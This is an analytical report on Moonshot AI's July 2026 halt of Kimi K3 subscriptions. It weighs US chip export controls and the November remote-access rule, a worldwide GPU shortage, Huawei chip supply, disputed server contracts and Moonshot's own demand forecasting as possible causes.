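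One limit is a score of 21,000 for total processing performance (TPP). For each number format a chip supports, BIS multiplies the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the format. The highest result is the chip's TPP. Nvidia's published speeds give the H200 a score of about 15,800 and the B300 about 54,000. The other limit is a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which matters for serving because decode speed is limited by bandwidth. The H200 has a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second and the B300 about 8,000.

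Exporters of H200s must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers. For each product, they may ship to China and Macau at most half the number they ship to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the country. The applicant must also list any remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. BIS can still refuse an application that meets all these conditions.

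The rules also depended on the route:

| How a Chinese company might get the chips | US rule in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| H200s shipped from the US to China | Licence needed, decided case by case |
| H200s shipped to China from another country | Licence needed, normally refused |
| H200s shipped to the company's own data centre abroad | Licence needed, normally refused |
| Blackwell chips shipped to the company anywhere | Licence needed, normally refused |
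| Either kind, rented in a foreign company's data centre | Generally no licence needed |

An American supplier therefore had some hope of getting a licence to send H200s to Moonshot in Beijing, but not to a Moonshot data centre in Thailand. Even an American licence might not have been enough, because China has its own import controls (Ferreira, 2026, *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*).

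Renting chips through a cloud service had long fallen outside the export rules, because BIS defined an export as shipping hardware or transferring software abroad. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, traces this position to advice BIS gave in January 2009 and confirmed in 2014. If a customer in Beijing sent data to a computer in Bangkok and got the results back, the chips stayed in Bangkok, so nobody had exported them to China.

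In practice, the US also let suppliers ship advanced chips to a Thai-owned data centre without a licence. The Biden administration had planned a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A Thai company could buy Blackwell chips and rent them to a Chinese lab that was not allowed to buy them.

### Kratsios's accusation and the plans for Kimi K4

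On 22 July, three days after the halt, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of breaking the export rules. He wrote on X that the company had acquired servers with GB300s, a type of Blackwell chip, and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". In the same post, he accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model.

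Kratsios published no evidence, and neither Moonshot nor Nvidia responded to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He did not say how many chips were involved, and his word "likely" suggests he was inferring what Moonshot had used them for.

The two claims about chips also differ legally. Anyone who supplied GB300 servers to Moonshot needed a licence that BIS would normally have refused. In a May memo, officials had reaffirmed that companies could not sell Blackwell chips to Chinese firms. But if Moonshot only rented time on a Thai company's GB300s, Wiley's account of the rules suggests this was legal. The government disagrees at least in part. In its November rule, BIS made several assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments that Chinese companies had used remotely. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls them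 "contestable".

A week later, The Information, a technology news site, supported part of the accusation. Three people with knowledge of the matter told the site that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. Two people said the company was already discussing Kimi K4, a significantly larger model, and two of the three said it was seeking more Blackwells to develop K4. Chen (2026) relayed the report on 29 July in *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4*.

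This is better evidence than the post on X, because several people confirmed the use of Blackwells and the site's reporters presumably knew who they were. But these people may have had the same original source as Kratsios, and what The Information published does not confirm that the chips were in Thailand or that Moonshot owned any of them.

Both reports concern training, so they show that Moonshot probably had access to some of Nvidia's best chips before July, but not that it could use them to serve Kimi's customers. A lab can rent a cluster for a few months, train a model and return the chips before the model attracts any users. If Moonshot still had the chips in July, it would have had to choose between using them for K3's subscribers and starting work on K4.

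Chinese chips were another possibility. ChinaTechNews mentions that Z.ai has a data centre that runs only on them. It is not known how many of these chips, if any, Moonshot used to serve K3.

### Talks with European data centres

By November, Moonshot was reportedly looking for chips mainly to run its models. CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one European data centre to lease clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs for inference, and had also shown interest in capacity for training. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* summarised the report on 5 November and described the chips as Nvidia Blackwells.

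The next day, Hess (2026), in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*, noted that American law did not restrict cloud companies from selling computing power to Chinese companies. European neoclouds, which specialise in renting out GPUs, could therefore probably have signed such leases legally in early November, though there is no report that any did.

Europe's distance from most of Kimi's Chinese users matters little for a model like K3. A round trip between Beijing and a European server takes a fraction of a second, while a long answer can take more than a minute to generate. European servers could also handle Moonshot's customers outside China.

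A cluster of 8,000 B300s could hold a thousand copies of K3, at eight GPUs per copy. By the earlier estimate of 450 GPUs per thousand programmers, it could serve almost 18,000 programmers at once, with no capacity to spare. Moonshot was therefore considering a large expansion. However, companies often ask about more capacity than they end up renting, so the talks do not show how much Moonshot needed at the time.

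### The disputed servers in Qingyang

On 10 November, Bloomberg reported that, according to financing documents, Moonshot had agreed in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, a national data-centre hub in western China. Stan relays that the rent was 432 million yuan ($64.8 million), or about $2 million per server. Bloomberg estimated that this was about four and a half times the going rate in the United States.

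The servers belonged to Lingmeixin, a Beijing company that presents itself online as a seller of DJI drones. It paid for them partly with a loan of 200 million yuan from Beijing Zhongguancun Bank, secured by the servers and its contract with Moonshot. It bought them from a company that mainly deals in alcoholic drinks, including the Chinese spirit Maotai, and had recently moved into AI. The documents do not show where that company got the servers, and Bloomberg could not establish whether anyone had obtained a US export licence.

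Moonshot disputes the documents' accuracy. It said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner and had not taken part in or approved the financing. Nvidia said the companies involved were not its customers and got no support from it, and Super Micro said it did no business with them.

The documents are more specific than anything Kratsios published, and a bank has good reason to check a contract before accepting it as security. But a borrower has a motive to exaggerate, because a well-known tenant and a high rent make a loan look safer. After Bloomberg asked for comment, Moonshot's name disappeared from the records. Someone may have removed it to correct an error or to hide a real deal. Moonshot could also have rented the servers through another company without dealing with Lingmeixin, although it has denied that the documents are accurate.

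If each server held the usual eight GPUs, the deal covered 256 chips, enough to run 32 copies of K3. By the earlier estimates, those copies could serve about 570 programmers or 7,600 people chatting at once. CNBC's figure for the European clusters is 31 times as large. Even if the deal was real, it would have added little to the capacity of a company with Moonshot's revenue.

The documents as reported do not specify whether the servers were for training or serving, but 256 chips are far too few to train another model like K3 in a reasonable time. A common estimate of the work involved is:

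training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Moonshot trained K2 on about 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 needed 30 trillion, its 104 billion active parameters would require about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. Suppose each B300 performs 1.5 × 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a third of its theoretical speed with 8-bit numbers. Training would then take about a year and a half on 256 chips, or 18 days on 8,000. The real times would be longer, because labs also run many experiments and train the model further with reinforcement learning. Serving seems the likelier purpose for the Qingyang servers, especially as Moonshot was trying to add capacity in August, though a small cluster can also be useful for experiments.

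The rent would have made it hard to profit from serving. The programmer with the coding agent pays $5.67 an hour at Moonshot's API prices and uses 27 minutes of GPU time, so a GPU that is always busy with such work earns about $12.50 an hour. The cost depends on the length of the lease:

| Length of lease | Rent per GPU-hour | Share of the time each GPU must be busy to cover the rent |
|---|---|---|
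| 2 years | $14.40 | More than 100 percent |
| 3 years | $9.60 | 77 percent |
| 5 years | $5.80 | 46 percent |

Programmers who all work the same eight hours would keep the GPUs busy only a third of the time. Moonshot might still have accepted a loss to keep its subscribers during a shortage.

Unlike the chips in Thailand or Europe, chips on this route would have physically entered China, so the old rules already required a licence for them. Stan cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that hundreds of thousands of restricted chips have been smuggled into China.

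### The rule of 19 November

On 15 November, the US government announced it would restrict remote access too. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. Unusually, it added that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

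*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes the rule as the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. The rule took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, so BIS may still change it after public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will be used in a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A Moonshot subsidiary in Singapore would therefore count as Chinese.

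The company that supplies or transfers the chips must get the licence, not Moonshot as the customer. A data centre operator may need one even if its chips never move. If a European company bought 8,000 B300s for European customers and now wants to rent them to Moonshot, the new rule requires a licence for this change of use, even if the company had nothing to do with the original export from the United States. The requirement also applies to chips built into a foreign-made server.

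Computing power is "significant" above a total TPP of 12 million. The number of chips this allows depends on their type:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | About 760 |
| Fastest chip eligible for case-by-case review in January | Just under 21,000 | About 570 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | About 220 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |

If the European clusters that CNBC described consisted of B300s, they would be about 36 times the threshold. The threshold is also too low for training large models. By the estimate above, 220 B300s would take nearly two years to train a model like K3 once.

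Serving is easier to divide among data centres, because separate copies of a model do not have to work together. A data centre with 220 B300s can run 27 copies of K3, so Moonshot might try to rent a small number of chips from each of many companies. But the rule also adds up the computing power of "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If Moonshot sent each request to whichever site was least busy, BIS might argue the sites were linked. Morrison Foerster regards the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for public comment.

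The rule probably does not stop American companies such as Together AI from hosting K3 for their own customers, most of whom are presumably not Chinese. It could stop them from running a large cluster on Moonshot's behalf, because it covers computing provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

BIS also added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it saw a risk that companies there would pass them on. The requirement applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. Companies with American headquarters are exempt, but suppliers must report shipments to them.

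Under a transition period, some shipments already on their way had 30 days to arrive. Morrison Foerster also mentions a "commercial recommender" exception, which, judging by its name, concerns systems that recommend things like videos or products. A chatbot or coding agent would not obviously qualify.

Data centres that already provided significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those that do not get one "face future export restrictions". If Moonshot was still renting a large cluster in Thailand, it might have been able to keep using it for three more months. By the same rough estimate, that is long enough for 8,000 B300s to do the main training of a model considerably larger than K3.

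Many operators may stop serving Chinese customers sooner to avoid the risk. On 17 November, two days before the rule took effect, Morales (2026) reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* that Nvidia had warned its customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

### The cancelled deal in Indonesia and the wait for Kimi K4

Moonshot dropped one deal within days of the announcement. The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips* reported that Moonshot had planned to use Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. The timing strongly suggests that the rule was the reason. Indonesia was also a particularly difficult place for such a deal, because an Indonesian company now needs a licence to import any advanced chips, and the operator needs one to rent a large number of them to a Chinese customer.

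The price gives only a rough idea of how many chips were involved. $150 million would rent about 590 chips at the rate in the Qingyang documents, or about 2,700 at the American rate that Bloomberg used for comparison, if the leases were equally long. Both numbers are well above the new threshold for Blackwells but far below the 8,000 GPUs that Moonshot had reportedly discussed in Europe. It is unclear whether Moonshot wanted the Indonesian chips for training or serving.

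The deal also shows that Moonshot was still trying to rent Blackwells abroad in November, four months after Kratsios's accusation. Moonshot probably didn't have enough chips in China, since it would otherwise have had little reason to rent abroad, especially with a Hong Kong listing only months away and American officials threatening sanctions.

Losing access to rented Blackwells could also delay Kimi K4, because The Information reported in July that Moonshot needed more of these chips to train it. With half the chips, the same training run would take roughly twice as long, so a three-month run would take about six months.

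Under the new rule, Moonshot may still be able to rent small clusters of Nvidia chips abroad, use existing ones until February or find an operator that gets a licence. It could also make K4 smaller than planned, or take GPUs away from serving and risk another shortage for its subscribers.

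## How far US export controls explain the shortage

Moonshot was still looking for GPUs in November, four months after it ran short of them. US export controls made that search difficult, but they are not the only possible reason for the halt in July. GPUs and memory chips were scarce worldwide in 2026, so Moonshot might have struggled to find spare GPUs even without the controls. It had also underestimated demand. And because it did not release K3's weights until 27 July, everyone who wanted the model before then had to use its service.

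The evidence should look different depending on which of these mattered most:

| If the main cause was | One would expect |
|---|---|
| US export controls | Chinese labs ran short while American ones had enough, and the same GPUs cost more in China than elsewhere |
| A worldwide shortage | American labs limited their customers too, and GPU rents were high everywhere |
| Moonshot's planning | The shortage ended soon after Moonshot ordered more GPUs and other companies began to host K3 |

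The causes can also work together. Suppose Moonshot had expected 1,000 programmers to use K3 at once and had set aside 650 GPUs, enough to leave 30 percent spare, as in the earlier example. If 2,000 programmers came, they would need at least 900 GPUs, 250 more than Moonshot had set aside. Moonshot could have secured those GPUs before the launch if it had forecast demand better, rented them within days if there had been idle GPUs on the world market, or ordered them from any Nvidia supplier if there had been no export controls. Any one of these might have prevented the halt, so nobody can split the blame into shares that add up to 100 percent.

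### Training a model and serving it

The next day, news outlets linked the halt to China's computing constraints. Shen wrote in the South China Morning Post that Chinese labs still face shortages because US controls restrict both advanced chips and the equipment for making them, while China's own chip industry is trying to catch up. Semafor's *Demand for Chinese AI strains compute* (2026) presented the halt as a sign of how hard it is for Chinese companies to serve customers around the world. Neither article contains evidence about Moonshot's own GPUs.

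A day later, Semafor's *Kimi K3 model highlights China's burgeoning AI efforts* (2026) reported that analysts thought K3 showed the limits of the chip controls, which sounds like the opposite view.

Both views can be right. Export controls could fail to stop Moonshot from making K3 and still leave it unable to sell K3 to everyone who wanted it, because training uses chips for a few months, while serving uses them for as long as the model has users.

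Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, had made a related argument more than a year earlier in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). He expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, but argued that this comparison was only a snapshot and left out the United States' far larger and better stock of AI chips. The events of July 2026 fit his argument well, since K3 came close to the best American models and Moonshot had to turn customers away. But a lab that could buy plenty of chips could also have had to turn customers away if it had underestimated demand.

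After K3's launch, Anika Somaia, who works at Google DeepMind, wrote that a small lab can reduce the computing needed to make a frontier model "even if it can't afford to serve one", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, had said that the scarcity of chips "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune (2026).

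Efficiency helps less with serving a model than with training it. Halving the cost of a training run saves that money for good, but a lab that halves the cost of an answer can serve only twice as many people, and a popular model may attract more than that. K3 was also less efficient than its design suggests. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, found it "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. Ball works for a competitor, but K3's long reasoning at launch supports his remark.

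### What China had to run K3 on

China has far fewer AI chips than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centres by satellite, studied one of China's largest, a Huawei site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the site holds about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. It uses the size and number of the buildings' cooling units to estimate how much power the chips could draw, and Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips they are.

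To compare sites, Epoch converts all chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would match their computing speed. A 910C counts as 0.76 and a B300 as about 2.5. Horinger has the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, and even the upper end is about an eighth of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye found just two other Chinese sites likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to export controls.

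When Moonshot ran short of GPUs in July 2026, Horinger, one of China's largest AI sites, had the computing power of 41,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It had been at that level since May and grew when another building opened in August. The 8,000 Blackwell GPUs that Moonshot reportedly discussed with a European company would equal about 20,000 H100s if they were B300s, or about half of Horinger's capacity in July.

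Sales figures show the same gap on a national scale. Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, according to Cottier and Bye. Together, these chips equal about 690,000 H100s in computing power, roughly 60 percent of Colossus 2. China's total capacity is larger because it also has other Chinese chips and many from Nvidia, but Huawei was installing 910Cs in its newest buildings at Horinger.

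China may still have had enough chips for Kimi. If K3 ran as efficiently on Huawei's chips as on Nvidia's, Horinger alone could have served about 36,000 programmers at once in July, based on the earlier estimate of 450 GPUs per thousand programmers. But Moonshot had to compete for such capacity with every other Chinese company that wanted to train or serve a model.

The export controls hurt Moonshot mainly by limiting how many good chips it could get. It did not necessarily need Nvidia's newest chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that H200s come close to Blackwells on many inference workloads, though Blackwells are up to five times better on the ones that suit them best. K3 may be closer to those workloads. IFP warned that Blackwell's lead could grow if developers used its low-precision arithmetic, which suits K3's 4-bit weights. Still, a large supply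 of H200s would have helped Moonshot a great deal.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

By December 2026, DeepSeek was serving its popular V4.1 Flash model on Chinese chips, Huawei's Ascend. DeepSeek wrote that the chips were already handling large-scale user traffic, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*, and it released the production code it uses to run the model on them, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports.

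DeepSeek also published figures from its live service, which uses the Ascend 950DT. Requests averaged 98,440 input tokens, yet half got their first output token within 277 milliseconds, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports. This is possible because 97.2 percent of the input came from the cache, which leaves about 2,760 new tokens per request. One card can process those in about a tenth of a second, at a rate of 26,030 new tokens per second. DeepSeek's much larger figure of 929,600 tokens per second per card includes cached input. A single conversation gets about 138 output tokens per second.

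DeepSeek calculates that each Huawei card brings in about 118 yuan ($18) an hour at off-peak prices. By the earlier estimate, a GPU that only serves K3 to programmers earns about $12.50 an hour at Moonshot's API prices. The companies sell different models at different prices, and both figures are revenue, not profit, but Huawei's chips are evidently good enough for a commercial service.

Chinese chips would have been little help to Moonshot in July. V4.1 Flash is a much lighter model than K3, and DeepSeek's engineers had put months of work into the software. On 30 September DeepSeek released Ascend versions of several of its programs, including FlashMLA, which handles the type of attention that K3 uses in 24 of its layers. Moonshot would have had to adapt its own method, Kimi Delta Attention, for the other 69. It may have done so since, but it has not announced that K3 runs on Chinese chips.

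Huawei also could not supply enough AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Chinese demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeded supply by so much that the company shelved plans to sell them worldwide. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs", although they expect it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

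Export controls also limit Huawei's production. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) calculates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, based on the number of chips each company makes and the speed of each chip. One bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as China could supply that year, it would still produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

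So export controls reached Moonshot by two routes. They kept it from buying Nvidia's best chips, and they kept Huawei from making enough replacements.

### Limits at American labs

US export controls do not stop American labs from buying Nvidia chips, so the controls cannot explain a shortage at an American lab. Anthropic, an American lab, rationed its best model in the same week that Moonshot stopped selling subscriptions.

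Until 19 July, subscribers to all of Anthropic's paid plans could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. Anthropic had also temporarily raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50 percent, according to an announcement quoted by Willison (2026). From 20 July, only the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans included Fable 5. Subscribers to these plans could still spend half of their weekly limit on it, but the temporary increase had ended, so a programmer on a Max plan could use Fable 5 a third less than the week before. Subscribers to the $20 Pro plan got one $100 credit and then had to pay by the token.

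Anthropic acknowledged that demand for Fable had been hard to manage and frustrating for users, and said it was still investing in capacity, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium*.

However, the new limits were more generous than Anthropic's original plan, which was to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions. Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*, attributes that plan to concerns about computing capacity. He thinks competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, and perhaps from K3, forced Anthropic to drop it, and he wondered whether Anthropic would have to train less to free GPUs for subscribers. If K3 did play a part, it helped push Anthropic to offer more of its best model in the same week that Moonshot was unable to accept new K3 users.

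A company may limit subscribers to control costs even when its GPUs are not full. Months later, Anthropic still charged Pro subscribers extra for every Fable model, but the model's price is enough to explain that. At $50 per million output tokens, a $20 subscription would pay for 400,000 tokens, which the programmer with the coding agent would use up in less than three hours. Anthropic also spoke mainly of cost when it announced weekly limits for Claude in July 2025. It expected the limits to affect fewer than 5 percent of subscribers and mentioned one who had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of the model on a $200 plan (quoted in Willison, 2025).

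A limit that applies only at busy times is better evidence of a hardware shortage, because a GPU that would otherwise be idle costs little to use. Anthropic introduced such a limit earlier in 2026, making subscribers use up their five-hour allowance faster on weekdays between 5am and 11am Pacific time. Their weekly allowance stayed the same. The company said this would help it manage growing demand and would affect about 7 percent of users, according to Briefly's *Anthropic throttles Claude subscriptions to meet capacity*. OpenAI had similarly restricted ChatGPT's new image generator temporarily in March 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that its GPUs were "melting".

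The whole industry was competing for the same components. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) attributes "material shortages" of GPUs and the memory chips that go with them to the AI boom. A memory shortage is a particular problem for a model as large as K3.

The shortage was worldwide, so Moonshot would probably have felt it under any US policy. But American labs did not have to go as far as Moonshot did. Anthropic reduced what some customers got but kept selling subscriptions.

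### A shortage of chips or of money

Moonshot may also have been unable to pay for the GPUs it wanted. Brookings blames the limited computing power of Chinese labs on both export controls and a lack of capital. Alibaba, one of the biggest spenders in China, plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

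Moonshot is much smaller than any of these, but it had raised $2 billion in May. The disputed Qingyang contract, with a rent about four and a half times the American rate, gives a rough idea of how far that would go. For a cluster of 8,000 GPUs on a lease of the same length, the two rates give very different bills:

| Rent | 1,000 servers (8,000 GPUs) | Share of the $2 billion raised in May |
|---|---|---|
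| American rate | $450 million | 23 percent |
| Rate in the Qingyang documents | $2 billion | 100 percent |

Moonshot could have afforded the cluster at the American price, but the Chinese price would have left it no money for training or salaries. If the documents are accurate, export controls had made the GPUs too expensive for Moonshot by forcing companies in China to bid against each other for the few Blackwells in the country. However, the evidence for this is weak because it comes from a single disputed contract.

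Renting GPUs abroad should have been cheaper, and US rules generally allowed it in July. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, said after K3's launch that Chinese companies could easily rent GPUs there, which made part of the export controls pointless. If he is right, Moonshot could have rented more, and the controls explain little of the shortage.

Renting enough GPUs does not seem to have been that easy in practice. Semafor reports that Moonshot combined capacity from several cloud providers while developing K3. A company would normally prefer to rent one big cluster, since training works best when all the GPUs have fast connections to each other. Perhaps no provider had enough free GPUs, or few wanted such a prominent Chinese customer. A provider might also ask for a commitment of a year or more, which would be risky to sign after a single weekend of strong demand.

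### Moonshot's forecast and the eleven days without weights

In its letter to users on 19 July, Moonshot attributed the halt only to requests far exceeding its estimates. Lian Jye Su, the Omdia analyst, also considered this more likely to be the main reason. Moonshot's explanation is believable but also convenient, because a Chinese lab that uses Nvidia chips has little to gain from discussing its supply in public.

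A better forecast would have helped only if Moonshot had then paid for GPUs in advance, and export controls affect that decision too. At the Qingyang rent, assuming a three-year lease, 1,000 GPUs cost about $230,000 a day whether or not anyone uses them. At the American rate, they would cost about $51,000 a day. The higher price gives a company good reason to keep fewer GPUs in reserve, so Moonshot's apparently poor planning may partly have been a response to expensive chips.

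Other Chinese companies worked under the same export controls but were not all equally short of GPUs. Alibaba was selling a discounted preview of Qwen 3.8 on the weekend when Moonshot ran short, which it could hardly have done without spare GPUs. But in March it had closed the cheapest version of its coding plan to new subscribers. A large cloud company can move GPUs from one product to another when demand shifts, an option Moonshot lacks because it depends mostly on a single family of models.

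The Next Web described the release of the weights as a pressure valve, but Moonshot withheld them during the busiest days. An earlier release would have let API customers go elsewhere, but there is reason to doubt that it would have prevented the halt, because people who have just read about a new chatbot go to the company that made it. Moonshot ran short of API quota after K2.5 even though other companies could host that model. Similarly, DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on the day of its launch in January 2025, but its own service was soon struggling, and in February it stopped accepting new API payments for several weeks because it lacked server capacity.

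Moonshot could instead have launched K3 and its weights together on the 27th. Hosts such as Baseten would have been ready on the first day. But Moonshot would have lost eleven days of sales and missed the Shanghai AI conference, where it was showing K3 when the rush began.

US policy may also have increased demand for K3. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic was selling Fable 5 again by July, but customers outside the United States had learned that they could suddenly lose access to an American model. A model with downloadable weights probably looked safer to some of them. How many tried K3 for this reason is unknown.

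### Evidence that could separate the causes

Most of the figures that would show which cause mattered most are not public:

| Evidence | What it would show | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for the same GPU in China and abroad in July | A large gap would point to export controls, high rents everywhere to a worldwide shortage | One disputed contract from August |
| GPUs that Moonshot tried to reserve before the launch | Whether it ordered too few or could not get what it ordered | Nothing |
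| Load on Moonshot's clusters before and after 27 July | How much it mattered that nobody else could host K3 | Nothing |
| Date when subscriptions reopened | A quick reopening would point to a bad forecast | No reliable date |

If Moonshot lists its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, its prospectus may fill some of these gaps. If the prospectus shows that Moonshot signed a large commitment before 16 July to rent GPUs from a later date, that would suggest the company had foreseen the demand and was waiting for hardware.

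Moonshot's next launch, of K3.1 Pro on 24 October, is a partial test of this explanation because the US rules were the same as in July. Moonshot throttled its members again, but it responded by giving them an extra week's use rather than repeating the July halt. Export controls alone therefore cannot account for that halt. By October, Moonshot had had three months to find more GPUs, and an improved version of K3 probably attracted fewer new customers than K3 itself had.

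Kimi K4 will be a harder test, since Moonshot may have lost most of its access to rented Blackwells by the time it launches the model. If the company reserves every GPU it can get and still has to turn customers away while American labs have spare capacity, export controls will be the most likely reason.
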